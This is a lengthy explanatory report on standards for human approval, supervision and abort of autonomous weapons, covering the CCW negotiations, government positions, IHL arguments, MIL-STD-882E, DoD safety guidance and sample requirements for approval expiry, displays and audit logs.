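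A Senate committee proposed these provisions in June, and they are not law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text that both chambers had negotiated. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything a committee proposed, and only the enacted text will bind the Pentagon.

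### The UN text and the November decision

The UN expert group's mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In addition to measures for human control, its December 2025 draft, which had provisional consensus, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should also carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

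By July 2026 the draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, according to an ICRC working paper. But it now required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, terms that did not appear in the December draft.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, at a session that ran into the early hours of the next day. The four words had gone. Human Rights Watch lists three other cuts, each of which removed something present in the December draft:

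- references to the design and development of the weapons, which leaves mainly their use;
- references to international law in general, which leaves only IHL;
- the reference to ethical considerations.

The removal of design and development from the text probably matters most for a technical standard, because a standard applies before anyone uses the weapon. A government could now argue that it has no obligations under the text until a commander has the weapon. Narrowing the text to IHL also excludes human rights law, which governs police work, and the ICRC had warned that police could end up with autonomous weapons built to attack people.

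Reliability and traceability were also among the easiest parts of the draft to test. A tester can measure how often a weapon fails, and an investigator can check whether its records show why it attacked a particular lorry. Removing reliability and traceability from the draft took away wording that a standards committee could have cited. It didn't make unpredictable weapons lawful, since a commander can hardly limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

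Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, though it does not attribute each cut to a particular state. If the United States did object to explainability, its reason was probably not technical, because the Pentagon's directive requires technology that staff can audit and explain. Governments often reject duties in a text they can't rewrite, even when they have accepted the same duties in their own policies.

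Despite the cuts, the report affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By then, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

At the review conference in November, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold describes how the wording changed over the final night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

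The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. Anyone writing a technical standard before 2029 probably can't count on having a CCW treaty to refer to.

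### Where the main governments stand

In November, Austria, with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the push for a binding protocol. These governments and their supporters argue that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The ICRC too wants a treaty, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature. It has trouble imagining a realistic battle in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

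The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia contends that existing IHL covers these weapons, and has said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both countries largely oppose new binding international rules, but for different reasons. The United States has a detailed domestic policy and objects mainly to being bound by an international one.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper, it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn and extend their functions beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a working stop control would be enough to exempt it, and the ban would apply only to weapons that very few militaries would want to buy.

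Britain has long held that existing law is sufficient. Its Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The later UN drafts use similar wording, but with "control" instead of "involvement".

Turkey has not committed to a position. It abstained, as China did, when a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 in 2023 for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It has a direct interest in where limits are set, because a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, a strike drone that, according to a 2021 UN report, may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a link to its operator. Tan notes that the manufacturer disputes this.

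### Whether the law requires a person to decide on each attack

All these governments accept that IHL applies. They disagree about what it already demands, and the most important question for an engineer is whether it obliges a person to decide on every attack. If it does, only in-the-loop weapons are lawful. The argument that it does runs like this:

1. IHL binds states and people, not machines.
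2. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack.
3. Meeting these duties takes a judgement about the actual target and its surroundings at the time of the attack.
4. Only a person can make that judgement, because weighing civilian lives against military advantage is not a calculation.
5. A person cannot make it reliably in advance, because circumstances change.
6. So a person must decide on each attack, shortly before it happens.

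The December draft affirms that the law binds people and not machines, which hardly anyone disputes. This principle alone does little to show that a person must control an autonomous weapon after launch, because the law already binds the commander who launches it.

The phrase "every attack" is less simple, because lawyers can treat an operation of many engagements as a single attack. When Britain and several other NATO members joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that they would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. If twenty drones launched against one armoured column are one attack, one human decision might cover them all. The Protocol limits this reading by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

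The ICRC and its critics usually disagree over the claim that only people can weigh lives against military advantage. But a defender of autonomous weapons can accept this claim and still dispute the ICRC's conclusion. The weapon need not make the judgement if the commander has already made it, for instance by sending the weapon only where there are no civilians to harm. The argument therefore depends on whether a person can make the judgement in advance.

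Horowitz answers that people do this all the time. A pilot who fires a guided missile has made the last human decision about it, and a more capable seeker does not change that. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft sent to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, where the commander who sends it has authorised the force and is accountable for the result. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank because it could meet such varied situations and targets, and he suggests, as a rule of thumb, that autonomy is easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner".

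A decision to attack made in advance relies on facts that may change before the strike, and some facts change faster than others. A warship will still be a warship an hour later. The ICRC's counterexample is a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return, so a strike that would have been lawful at noon hits an ordinary bus at one o'clock. The facts can change even faster when the target is a soldier, who can surrender in a second or two.

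Tan describes a similar problem with groups. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the swarm then searches the area for tanks it classifies as part of the same formation, it is doubtful that the commander's decision still covers what it attacks.

The duty to cancel an attack depends on a mistake becoming apparent, which cannot happen if nobody is watching. The law requires only feasible precautions, but this requirement covers the choice of weapon as well as the conduct of the attack. Even if enemy jamming makes cancelling infeasible, that does not by itself excuse a commander who chose a weapon that nobody could call back.

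As a general statement of current law, the argument for individual approval fails. It would make the Phalanx's automatic mode unlawful, though navies have used it for decades, and even the ICRC's proposals would allow autonomous attacks on missiles and warships within limits. People can approve attacks in advance, but their decision is sound only while the facts they relied on stay true. A standard should therefore give each human decision an expiry time, short enough that the target and its surroundings are unlikely to change before then. A commander who has just had a patch of open sea searched from the air might reasonably authorise attacks on enemy warships there for an hour. In a village street, the same commander's judgement might be out of date within a minute, so a person would need to approve each engagement.

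## Existing military standards and who could adopt a new one

No published military or civil standard appears to be devoted to how people approve, supervise or stop a weapon's attacks, though armed forces may have restricted ones. Parts of such a standard are scattered across documents on safety engineering, display design, data links and AI. For example, a US safety guide from 2021 recommends that an operator's approval of a target expire after a set time, though the guide is not mandatory.

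### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

The broadest of these documents is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. It sets out how engineers should find hazards in military equipment, judge the risks and reduce them. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version.

For a mechanical part, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The department doesn't think this works for software, because past data can't show how often a newly written function will fail. Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control over dangerous hardware. The standard divides this control into five categories. The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly the programme must check the software. The table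 shows the results for accidents that could kill someone.

| Software control category | What the software does | Index | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | The same |
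| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | None of these | 5 | None |

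MIL-STD-882E and the US directive use "semi-autonomous" differently. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon waits for an operator to choose the target. Semi-autonomous software in MIL-STD-882E acts by itself but leaves time to intervene, which is closer to a weapon with a human on the loop.

Suppose the software in a ship's gun could mistake a friendly helicopter for a missile. Because people could die, the accident is classed as "catastrophic", the highest severity. If the gun fires too fast for anyone to intervene, its software counts as autonomous and the index is 1. The programme then has to analyse the software at every level, down to the code.

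If the crew also had eight seconds' warning and a stop control that worked independently of the tracking software, the category would change to semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1 and the checks would be the same. To reach an index of 2, the gun might have to wait for a crew member to complete the firing command, and the crew would need independent ways of recognising the helicopter, such as a camera and the helicopter's identification signal. The programme could then leave out the analysis of the code.

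For accidents that could kill, the index is therefore the same whether or not a supervisor has time to intervene. It differs only in the next severity class down, which includes accidents that could put three people in hospital. This is a reasonable rule for checking software, since faults in the code should be fixed even if there is a supervisor. But a manufacturer can't use a good index as evidence that a supervisor can intervene successfully, because the standard sets no minimum time for intervention and no success rate.

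The standard also doesn't define "control entity". The department's 2021 guide for unmanned systems defines the term as a human or software, so under that definition a second piece of software could complete the firing command. A programme can still go ahead with its checks unfinished. At index 1, the manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

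MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways to reduce risk. Engineers should remove the hazard if they can, then consider design changes, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training, in that order. A supervisor who has to notice a warning and react correctly depends heavily on the two lowest-ranked methods. A safety engineer would therefore prefer a gun that physically cannot fire towards the helicopter's approach path. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't address the legal argument for having a person decide on an attack.

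The biggest gap is deliberate harm, because the standard is concerned with accidents, which it calls "mishaps". Except for some environmental damage, only unintentional harm counts as a mishap. The term would cover shooting down the friendly helicopter but not deliberately bombing a house with a family inside, even if the attack were unlawful.

The 2023 amendment slightly narrowed this gap. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that it added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among those programmes should identify. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment had mentioned a pre-planned way to abort an attack after launch as one feature to incorporate into safety reviews. None of the changes Hales lists mentions such a feature or alters the software tables.

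### Guidance on approving and stopping an attack

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) comes closest to the subject. It updated a 2007 guide. A presentation to the National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade body, had criticised the older guide for letting autonomous systems take over any function and including nothing to ensure a human in the loop "at any level".

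The new guide has 36 short precepts, with notes on each. Several deal directly with human control:

- Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria that the operator has set or verified.
- Autonomous functions should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has "predefined".
- If communications fail unexpectedly, the weapon should not select new targets, and earlier approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission.
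- The operator should be able to abort the mission, "if appropriate and feasible", through a function separate from the AI software.
- The operator should be able to switch off learning, and newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

All of these precepts use "should", so they are not binding. A programme that departs from one should record its reasons, and the official responsible for accepting risk should review any added danger. This is stronger than ordinary advice because it leaves a record that someone can question later.

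The precept on consent is weaker than it appears because one of the guide's own examples treats launching the weapon as authorisation to fire. A Harpy crew could therefore argue that it had consented to every attack by launching the munition with a library of hostile signals. The precept on targets doesn't rule out this argument, since "predefined" could mean a particular radar or a type of radar. Elsewhere the notes are stricter and state that AI should not control the firing function at all. A binding standard would need to resolve this inconsistency.

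The guide is more helpful on the design of checks. It introduces the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which a person or a simple program reviews what the AI plans to do. The reviewer can step in if the system is supervised, and must approve the plan if it is semi-autonomous. Testers can verify a simple, predictable checkpoint much more easily than a learning system, so the checkpoint can enforce fixed limits even when nobody can fully predict the AI. For example, it could reject any target outside the permitted area.

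In one of the guide's examples, an abort switch might require two separate actions in a set order to prevent accidental use. Each extra action takes time, which matters for a supervisor with eight seconds, so a standard would have to settle the conflict between preventing accidents and allowing a fast abort. The guide doesn't specify how fast an abort must be and leaves the control's "timeliness" to human-factors guidance.

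Its references are also out of date. The notes on consent and targets cite numbered paragraphs of the 2012 US directive, which the 2023 directive cancelled, according to the annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

### Standards for operators, data links and AI

MIL-STD-1472, the US standard for designing military equipment around the people who use it, is the obvious place to look for the missing time limit. Document Center's *Human Engineering* (2020) lists revision H, from September 2020, as current. The 456-page standard covers systems, equipment and facilities of every kind. Like MIL-STD-882E, it binds suppliers when a contract cites it.

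An undated version of the text in PPI's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* sets a general requirement that the workload and time pressure a design creates "shall not exceed operator capabilities". A gun that gave its supervisor half a second to prevent a wrong attack would seem to violate this, but a tester would first need to know what trained supervisors can do in half a second, or in five seconds.

Revision G of the standard, since superseded, also set maximum response times for real-time systems such as fire control, according to PPI's *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012). These limit how long the operator waits for the machine, but they don't guarantee the operator any time to think. For example, a gun could respond to its stop button within a tenth of a second and still fire before the supervisor had understood the warning.

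NATO's STANAG 4586 defines common interfaces and levels of control for unmanned aircraft and their control stations, so that one ally's station can receive data from another ally's aircraft or, at the highest level, fly it from launch to landing. A stop command sent between two countries' systems needs a common format like this. The agreement covers the exchange of commands and data but leaves nations to decide who must approve an attack and how much time that person should have. It binds only the members that agree to implement it.

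Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024 as an instruction to its own staff. It covers responsibility, safety, testing and human-AI teams over the life of a system, and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Because it covers AI for office work as well as weapons, each project team has to work out how a person should approve or stop an attack.

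In 2024 a research group at the IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes standards, also released a framework that follows the human decisions in an autonomous military system's life, from the first proposal to retirement. The framework usefully shows that control begins before an operator sits down at a screen, but it is voluntary and has no criteria for passing or failing a system. A more formal document, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7:2026*, came out in February 2026 (iTeh Standards, 2026). It applies systems engineering to defence programmes, so it covers how to run a project rather than what the operator must control.

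Civil standards work may be just as useful. *Human AI Systems Test Evaluation*, a proposal from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), would cover how to test people and AI working together. It excludes legal compliance, so a weapons standard could borrow its test methods but would need another source for its aims.

Civil aviation also has firmer wording. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, requires automated systems to allow manual override and to keep the user in command. The rules use "shall" and make no exception for cases where this isn't "feasible". Weapons designers could not simply copy them, because airliner crews do not face an enemy jamming the controls.

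### How a new standard could take effect

Procurement is probably the quickest route to adopting a new standard. A March 2026 briefing by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, listed by UNODA, identified procurement as the phase when officials specify requirements for human-machine interaction. A ministry can put a standard in a contract and refuse weapons that fail the tests, without a treaty or the agreement of other ministries.

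If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E but names none of its individual tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

A non-government body such as the IEEE could write the standard. US agencies have to use non-government standards where this is lawful and practical, so the text could end up in Pentagon contracts. But it would have to contain obligations. Hales describes how a Pentagon working group looked for a replacement for MIL-STD-882E. The group identified 31 possible standards, found one worth evaluating closely, and rejected it, partly because its language was not contractually binding.

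Contracts also have limits. The ministry that writes a requirement can waive it, and its contracts do not cover drones that soldiers assemble in a workshop near the front.

A NATO agreement would reach more buyers and suit forces that fight together. If a Dutch officer supervises a German gun, both navies need to know what the gun does when the link fails. But NATO works by consensus, and members can decline to adopt a standard or adopt it with reservations. The agreement would not bind Russia, China or Israel, which are outside the alliance.

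Weapons reviews could be a third route for adopting a standard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) says it has carried out legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Wood and Hamilton distinguish the legal review from the senior officials' review under the US directive and from testing, though all three use much of the same evidence. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* describes a further joint military review, which assesses the safety of both crewed and autonomous weapons.

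A standard would give these reviewers comparable evidence. For example, a lawyer could see that trained supervisors had stopped 95 of 100 wrong attacks under specified conditions, instead of relying on a manufacturer's description of its "robust human oversight". The lawyer would still have to judge whether 95 was good enough for the places where commanders planned to use the weapon.

Software updates make review harder. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces have good reasons to retrain AI models on recent battlefield data, but even small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour, and testing may take longer than producing the next version. They propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development. This could catch problems earlier, though an adviser who helped design a weapon should not approve it. A standard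 could specify which changes require a full new trial and which need only a few repeated tests.

Domestic law can make a standard harder to waive. A legislature could require the defence ministry to adopt one, or withhold money for weapons that fail it. It could also set up a system for reporting incidents. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a draft US provision under which military and contractor staff could report AI systems that operated outside approved limits or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. A standards committee with access to those reports could base its requirements partly on real failures.

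A treaty annex would have the widest reach, and the CCW has a precedent in its 1996 amended protocol on mines, which sets technical requirements for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Diplomats can therefore agree on figures that an engineer can test, at least for a simple device. An annex on human control would be harder to write because the results depend on people as well as machines. CCW member states also have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty that could include one.

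### Conditions set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI software can also restrict its use through their terms. These restrictions matter because the same general-purpose model might summarise reports in one office and help choose targets in another, and a standard for a particular gun or drone might not cover the second use.

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested how well such conditions hold up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

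Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on technical grounds that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The company also argued in court that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide which military uses are acceptable. It also said that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

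The courts have ruled differently under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

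Each side has a serious point. Governments answer to voters and courts for how they use force, while a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails, and engineers in other industries routinely refuse to certify products for uses they consider unsafe. Neither position could serve as a standard, because a ban on "autonomous weapons" needs a definition and a test, and "any lawful purpose" sets no requirement an engineer can measure. The appeals ruling suggests that supplier conditions are a fragile safeguard, at least in the United States, because a company that insists on them may lose the customer.

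### Whether a standard would legitimise the weapons

People who want to ban autonomous weapons have reason to be suspicious of a standard for them, because a standard for building an acceptable unsupervised weapon implies that such a weapon can be acceptable. Manufacturers can advertise a certified weapon as responsible, and ministers can cite the certificate when critics ask whether the weapon should have been built.

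The history of landmines gives this objection some support. The United States stayed outside the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, and its officials have defended mines that destroy or deactivate themselves as a safer alternative. The CCW's technical requirements made that position more respectable than it would otherwise have been. But they did not prevent a ban, and negotiations outside the CCW produced the Ottawa treaty the year after the CCW adopted them.

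Even so, refusing to write a standard would not remove weapons such as the Phalanx and the Harpy, which are already in service. Without common tests, each government judges its own weapons by criteria that outsiders usually can't see. A standard could also exclude weapons that target people and state that passing its tests does not make a weapon lawful. The greater danger is a committee dominated by manufacturers, which might choose thresholds that their products already meet. Publishing the thresholds and the evidence behind them would at least make that easier to spot.

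The evidence is stronger for a different worry, that a standard would lock in immature practice. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) finds broad support for meaningful human control as an ideal but significant disagreement about how to put it into practice. Standards can also go a long time without a thorough revision. The working group on MIL-STD-882E first met in October 2021. Three years later, DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that the group had identified 62 gaps and that officials were still considering whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard.

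Small amendments can move faster. The Pentagon published its civilian-harm plan in August 2022 and the resulting change to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023, about three months after staff completed the draft. A new standard could use this by keeping its definitions and test methods in the main text and its numbers in an annex with a fixed review date. Requirements that specify results rather than designs, as NASA advises, would leave room for better displays and software. Where nobody can yet justify a pass mark, the first edition could require manufacturers to measure and report how many wrong attacks supervisors stop, and a later edition could set the threshold.

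## Human approval before each engagement

A standard for in-the-loop weapons would mostly specify how a person approves an engagement, what they must see first, what the approval covers and how it ends.

Armed forces already have rules like this for aircraft that attack close to their own troops. A controller clears each attack with the words "cleared hot". Under the strictest procedure in US Marine Corps training material, the controller must see the target and work out from the aircraft's position and heading that the weapon will not hit friendly troops. The aircrew must also have seen the target or a mark on it. Someone can check afterwards whether these requirements were met. They mainly protect friendly troops, though, so a standard would need equivalent requirements for civilians.

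*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents sample requirements that a NATO research group drafted for military AI. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project must supply the values in square brackets. The sample requirements below fill in some of these values for an armed drone, using illustrative numbers.

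### Giving an approval

The no-response default comes first:

> The weapon shall not release a munition unless it holds a valid approval for that engagement.

Under the first wording, the weapon holds fire if the operator is slow, the display crashes, the link is dead or the operator approves something else by mistake, because none of these produces a valid approval. A more obvious wording, "The weapon shall hold fire if the operator does not respond within 20 seconds", covers only the slow operator.

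The approval also has to be deliberate. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) notes that Article 36 originally asked for "a positive action by a human operator" to start an attack. Pressing a button is a positive action, but an operator can do it by accident or with little thought, as people can when they click "OK" on a computer.

> The interface shall require two separate actions, one to select the object and one to approve the attack. It shall not preselect approval.

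The two actions should use different controls, so that a double click cannot do both.

Next, the weapon needs proof that the approver is entitled to approve. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems lists commands from enemy operators, or from other autonomous systems, among its safety concerns. It also lets a human commander grant authority over a system, withdraw it or transfer it, but the recipient can be software. An in-the-loop standard would have to be narrower:

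> The weapon shall reject any approval that does not come from the person currently authorised to give it.

A login at the start of a shift does not reliably show who gave a later approval, because operators may swap seats during the shift. The weapon therefore has to check each approval and reject any genuine one that an enemy has recorded and resent. The guide recommends that one operator keep active control throughout a handover. A standard would also need to specify what happens to approvals already given. The safest rule is that they lapse unless the new operator reviews the evidence and confirms them.

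### What the approver must see

Under the American directive, the Department of Defense expects an interface to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This helps the operator understand the weapon, but the decision to approve an engagement also depends on the target and its surroundings.

| Item | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| The object | The display shall mark the nominated object on the most recent image. |
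| The evidence | The display shall show the sensor data behind the nomination, including at least one source that does not depend on the identification software. |
| The system's confidence | The display shall show how often similar nominations were correct in trials under similar conditions. |
| Known weaknesses | The display shall warn the operator when conditions differ from those in the trials. |
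| Civilians nearby | The display shall mark people and occupied buildings within the expected area of harm, and any part of that area the sensors cannot see. |
| Age of the data | The display shall show the age of each image and position in seconds. |

Confidence is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose the software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a district with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, such as tractors, lorries and buses, it will nominate about 9.5 tanks and 9.9 other vehicles. Slightly more than half of its nominations will be wrong, so an operator who sees "95%" beside each one will be badly misled. The display should show the share of nominations that prove correct in similar districts, or state that nobody has measured it.

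A map may show no civilians because none are present or because nobody has checked for them. The age of the data matters most for moving targets. A lorry travelling at 12 metres a second is 60 metres from where a five-second-old image shows it.

Extra information can hinder operators. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers dashboards that show part of how an AI reached its conclusion important, but warns that they add complexity, which can compromise human control. A standard could require the six items on the first screen and leave everything else one click away. Operators would still need training to use these displays, since Puscas warns of both too little and too much trust in the software.

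### What one approval covers and when it ends

> An approval shall authorise one engagement, with one type of munition, against only the objects that the operator selected.

The approval should specify the munition because it affects how much harm the attack could cause. An operator who accepts the risk that a small missile poses to a nearby house has not accepted the risk from a large one.

Expiry is usually described as a time limit on firing, but what matters to the people near the target is when the munition lands:

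> The weapon shall not release a munition unless the predicted impact falls before the approval expires.

Suppose an approval lasts 60 seconds and the missile flies for 20. If the missile must reach the target before the approval expires, the weapon has 40 seconds to release it. If the missile only has to be released before the approval expires, it could reach the target up to 80 seconds after the operator gave the approval.

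How long an approval should remain valid depends on the surroundings. For a vehicle heading towards houses, a rough upper limit is (*d* − *r*) / *v*, where *d* is the distance to the nearest house, *r* is the radius of expected harm and *v* is the vehicle's speed. With a village 650 metres ahead, a radius of 50 metres and a speed of 12 metres a second, the limit is 50 seconds. The formula sets no limit for a parked lorry, but people can still walk up to it, so the standard also needs a fixed maximum.

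Some changes should end an approval immediately. In the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), the concern is that a weapon without direct human control could strike a target that is no longer hostile, when a human might have noticed the change. An approval given 40 seconds earlier has a milder form of the same weakness. The list of cancelling changes would include at least these:

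- the weapon loses track of the object, even if it then finds one that looks the same;
- a person or civilian vehicle enters the expected area of harm;
- someone at the target appears to surrender;
- the software changes its identification of the object;
- the object leaves the area in which the operator may approve attacks.

> The weapon shall cancel the approval within one second of detecting a listed change.

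The weak word here is "detecting". No sensor can show that soldiers have handed a lorry back to the farmer who owns it. The operator may learn this by radio, and therefore needs a way to withdraw the approval:

> The weapon shall cancel the approval when the operator presses the withdrawal control once, at any time before the last abort point.

One press is enough to withdraw approval because an accidental withdrawal usually results in a missed chance to attack, while an accidental approval may kill someone. The display also has to confirm that the weapon received the withdrawal, or the operator may assume that a command lost to jamming has worked.

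The last abort point is the latest moment at which the weapon can still avoid the target. Horowitz and Scharre object to a general duty to allow aborts, because a thrown rock cannot be called back and only modern weapons can change course in flight. This is a good reason not to require every munition to be recallable, but if the last abort point is the moment of release, the display should show that before the operator approves. Armed forces already plan for late aborts where the weapon permits them. For example, when the US military revised its 2009 close air support doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, it added a discussion of aborting after launch.

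### What the system records

> The control station shall record enough for an investigator to replay the operator's display and actions for every nomination, including those the operator refused.

The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS calls for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL. A log entry that reads only "approved, 14:03:22" does not show investigators whether a bus was visible on the screen. The record should therefore include what the screen displayed, the approver's identity, every change of state and every withdrawal of approval, with times from a common clock. The control station should keep this record because an attack usually destroys the munition.

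Refusals give context to approvals. If an operator approved all 400 nominations in a month, either the software was extremely accurate or the operator was not really checking. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. A replay helps apply that principle fairly because it can show whether the operator ignored a clear warning or the display never gave one.

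### One engagement as a sequence of states

Engineers can combine these requirements by listing the states a system can be in and the conditions for moving between them. In the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, a system can be in only one state at a time, and whether a state is safe depends on what the system is doing. For example, "weapons armed" is unsafe during transport but acceptable during an attack.

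In this example, a drone is searching a road for lorries that carry rockets.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Nominated | The software matches an object to the target description and alerts the operator. |
| Nominated | Under review | An authorised operator selects the object. |
| Nominated or under review | Searching | The operator refuses, 60 seconds pass without an approval, or the weapon loses track of the object. |
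| Under review | Approved | The operator approves while all six display items are available. |
| Approved | Committed | The weapon confirms that the approval is valid and that impact will come before it expires, then releases the missile. |
| Approved | Aborted | The operator withdraws the approval, it expires, or a listed change occurs. |
| Committed | Aborted | The operator withdraws the approval or a listed change occurs, before the last abort point. |
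| Committed | Searching | The missile lands, which uses up the approval. |
| Aborted | Searching | The operator confirms that the weapon is in a safe state. |

The weapon can make only the transitions listed in the table. It cannot go directly from nominated to approved, which would skip the review, or from aborted back to approved. If it loses sight of a lorry behind a barn and then finds it, the operator has to review the lorry again.

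The US directive calls such a table a "state transition matrix", and changes to it may require new operational tests of the whole system. The 2021 guide warns that machines that learn may create new states. The standard should forbid a weapon from adding its own route to "committed", because the table would be worthless if it could.

Suppose the operator approves an attack on the lorry 650 metres from the village. The approval lasts 50 seconds and the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, so the drone must release it within 30 seconds. After ten seconds the lorry turns off the road and stops beside a row of market stalls. The drone detects people inside the expected area of harm, cancels the approval and moves to "aborted". Two minutes later the lorry drives away. The drone may then nominate it again but cannot use the old approval.

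A cancelled attack beside the stalls might still have been lawful. The law forbids excessive harm, and an operator might conclude that the rockets were about to kill far more people than the strike would. But when the operator approved the attack, nobody had assessed the risk to the people at the stalls, so somebody has to do it now.

The case is harder if the missile is already in the air. Suppose the drone releases it at 12 seconds, the attack can be aborted until 27 seconds, and impact is due at 32. If the lorry reaches the stalls at 20 seconds, the drone or the operator has seven seconds to divert the missile to empty ground that the operator checked beforehand. If the lorry reaches them at 29 seconds, nobody can stop the attack.

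No wording can remove that gap, but the operator can allow for it. The lorry can travel 60 metres in the last five seconds, so the display should mark civilians up to 60 metres beyond the ordinary area of harm. If there are civilians in that outer ring, the operator knows before approving that they may be inside the area of harm after it is too late to abort.

### Batches, classes and bare recommendations

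A single approval often covers several targets. Brady (2020), a US major, recreates a radio call from the campaign against Islamic State in which the target is "a column of vehicles" and the aircraft is to drop one bomb every 30 seconds. Attacking ten vehicles with one bomb each would take four and a half minutes. The first bomb would hit roughly what the controller had approved, but by the tenth, drivers might have fled or surrendered and a civilian car might have pulled in behind the column.

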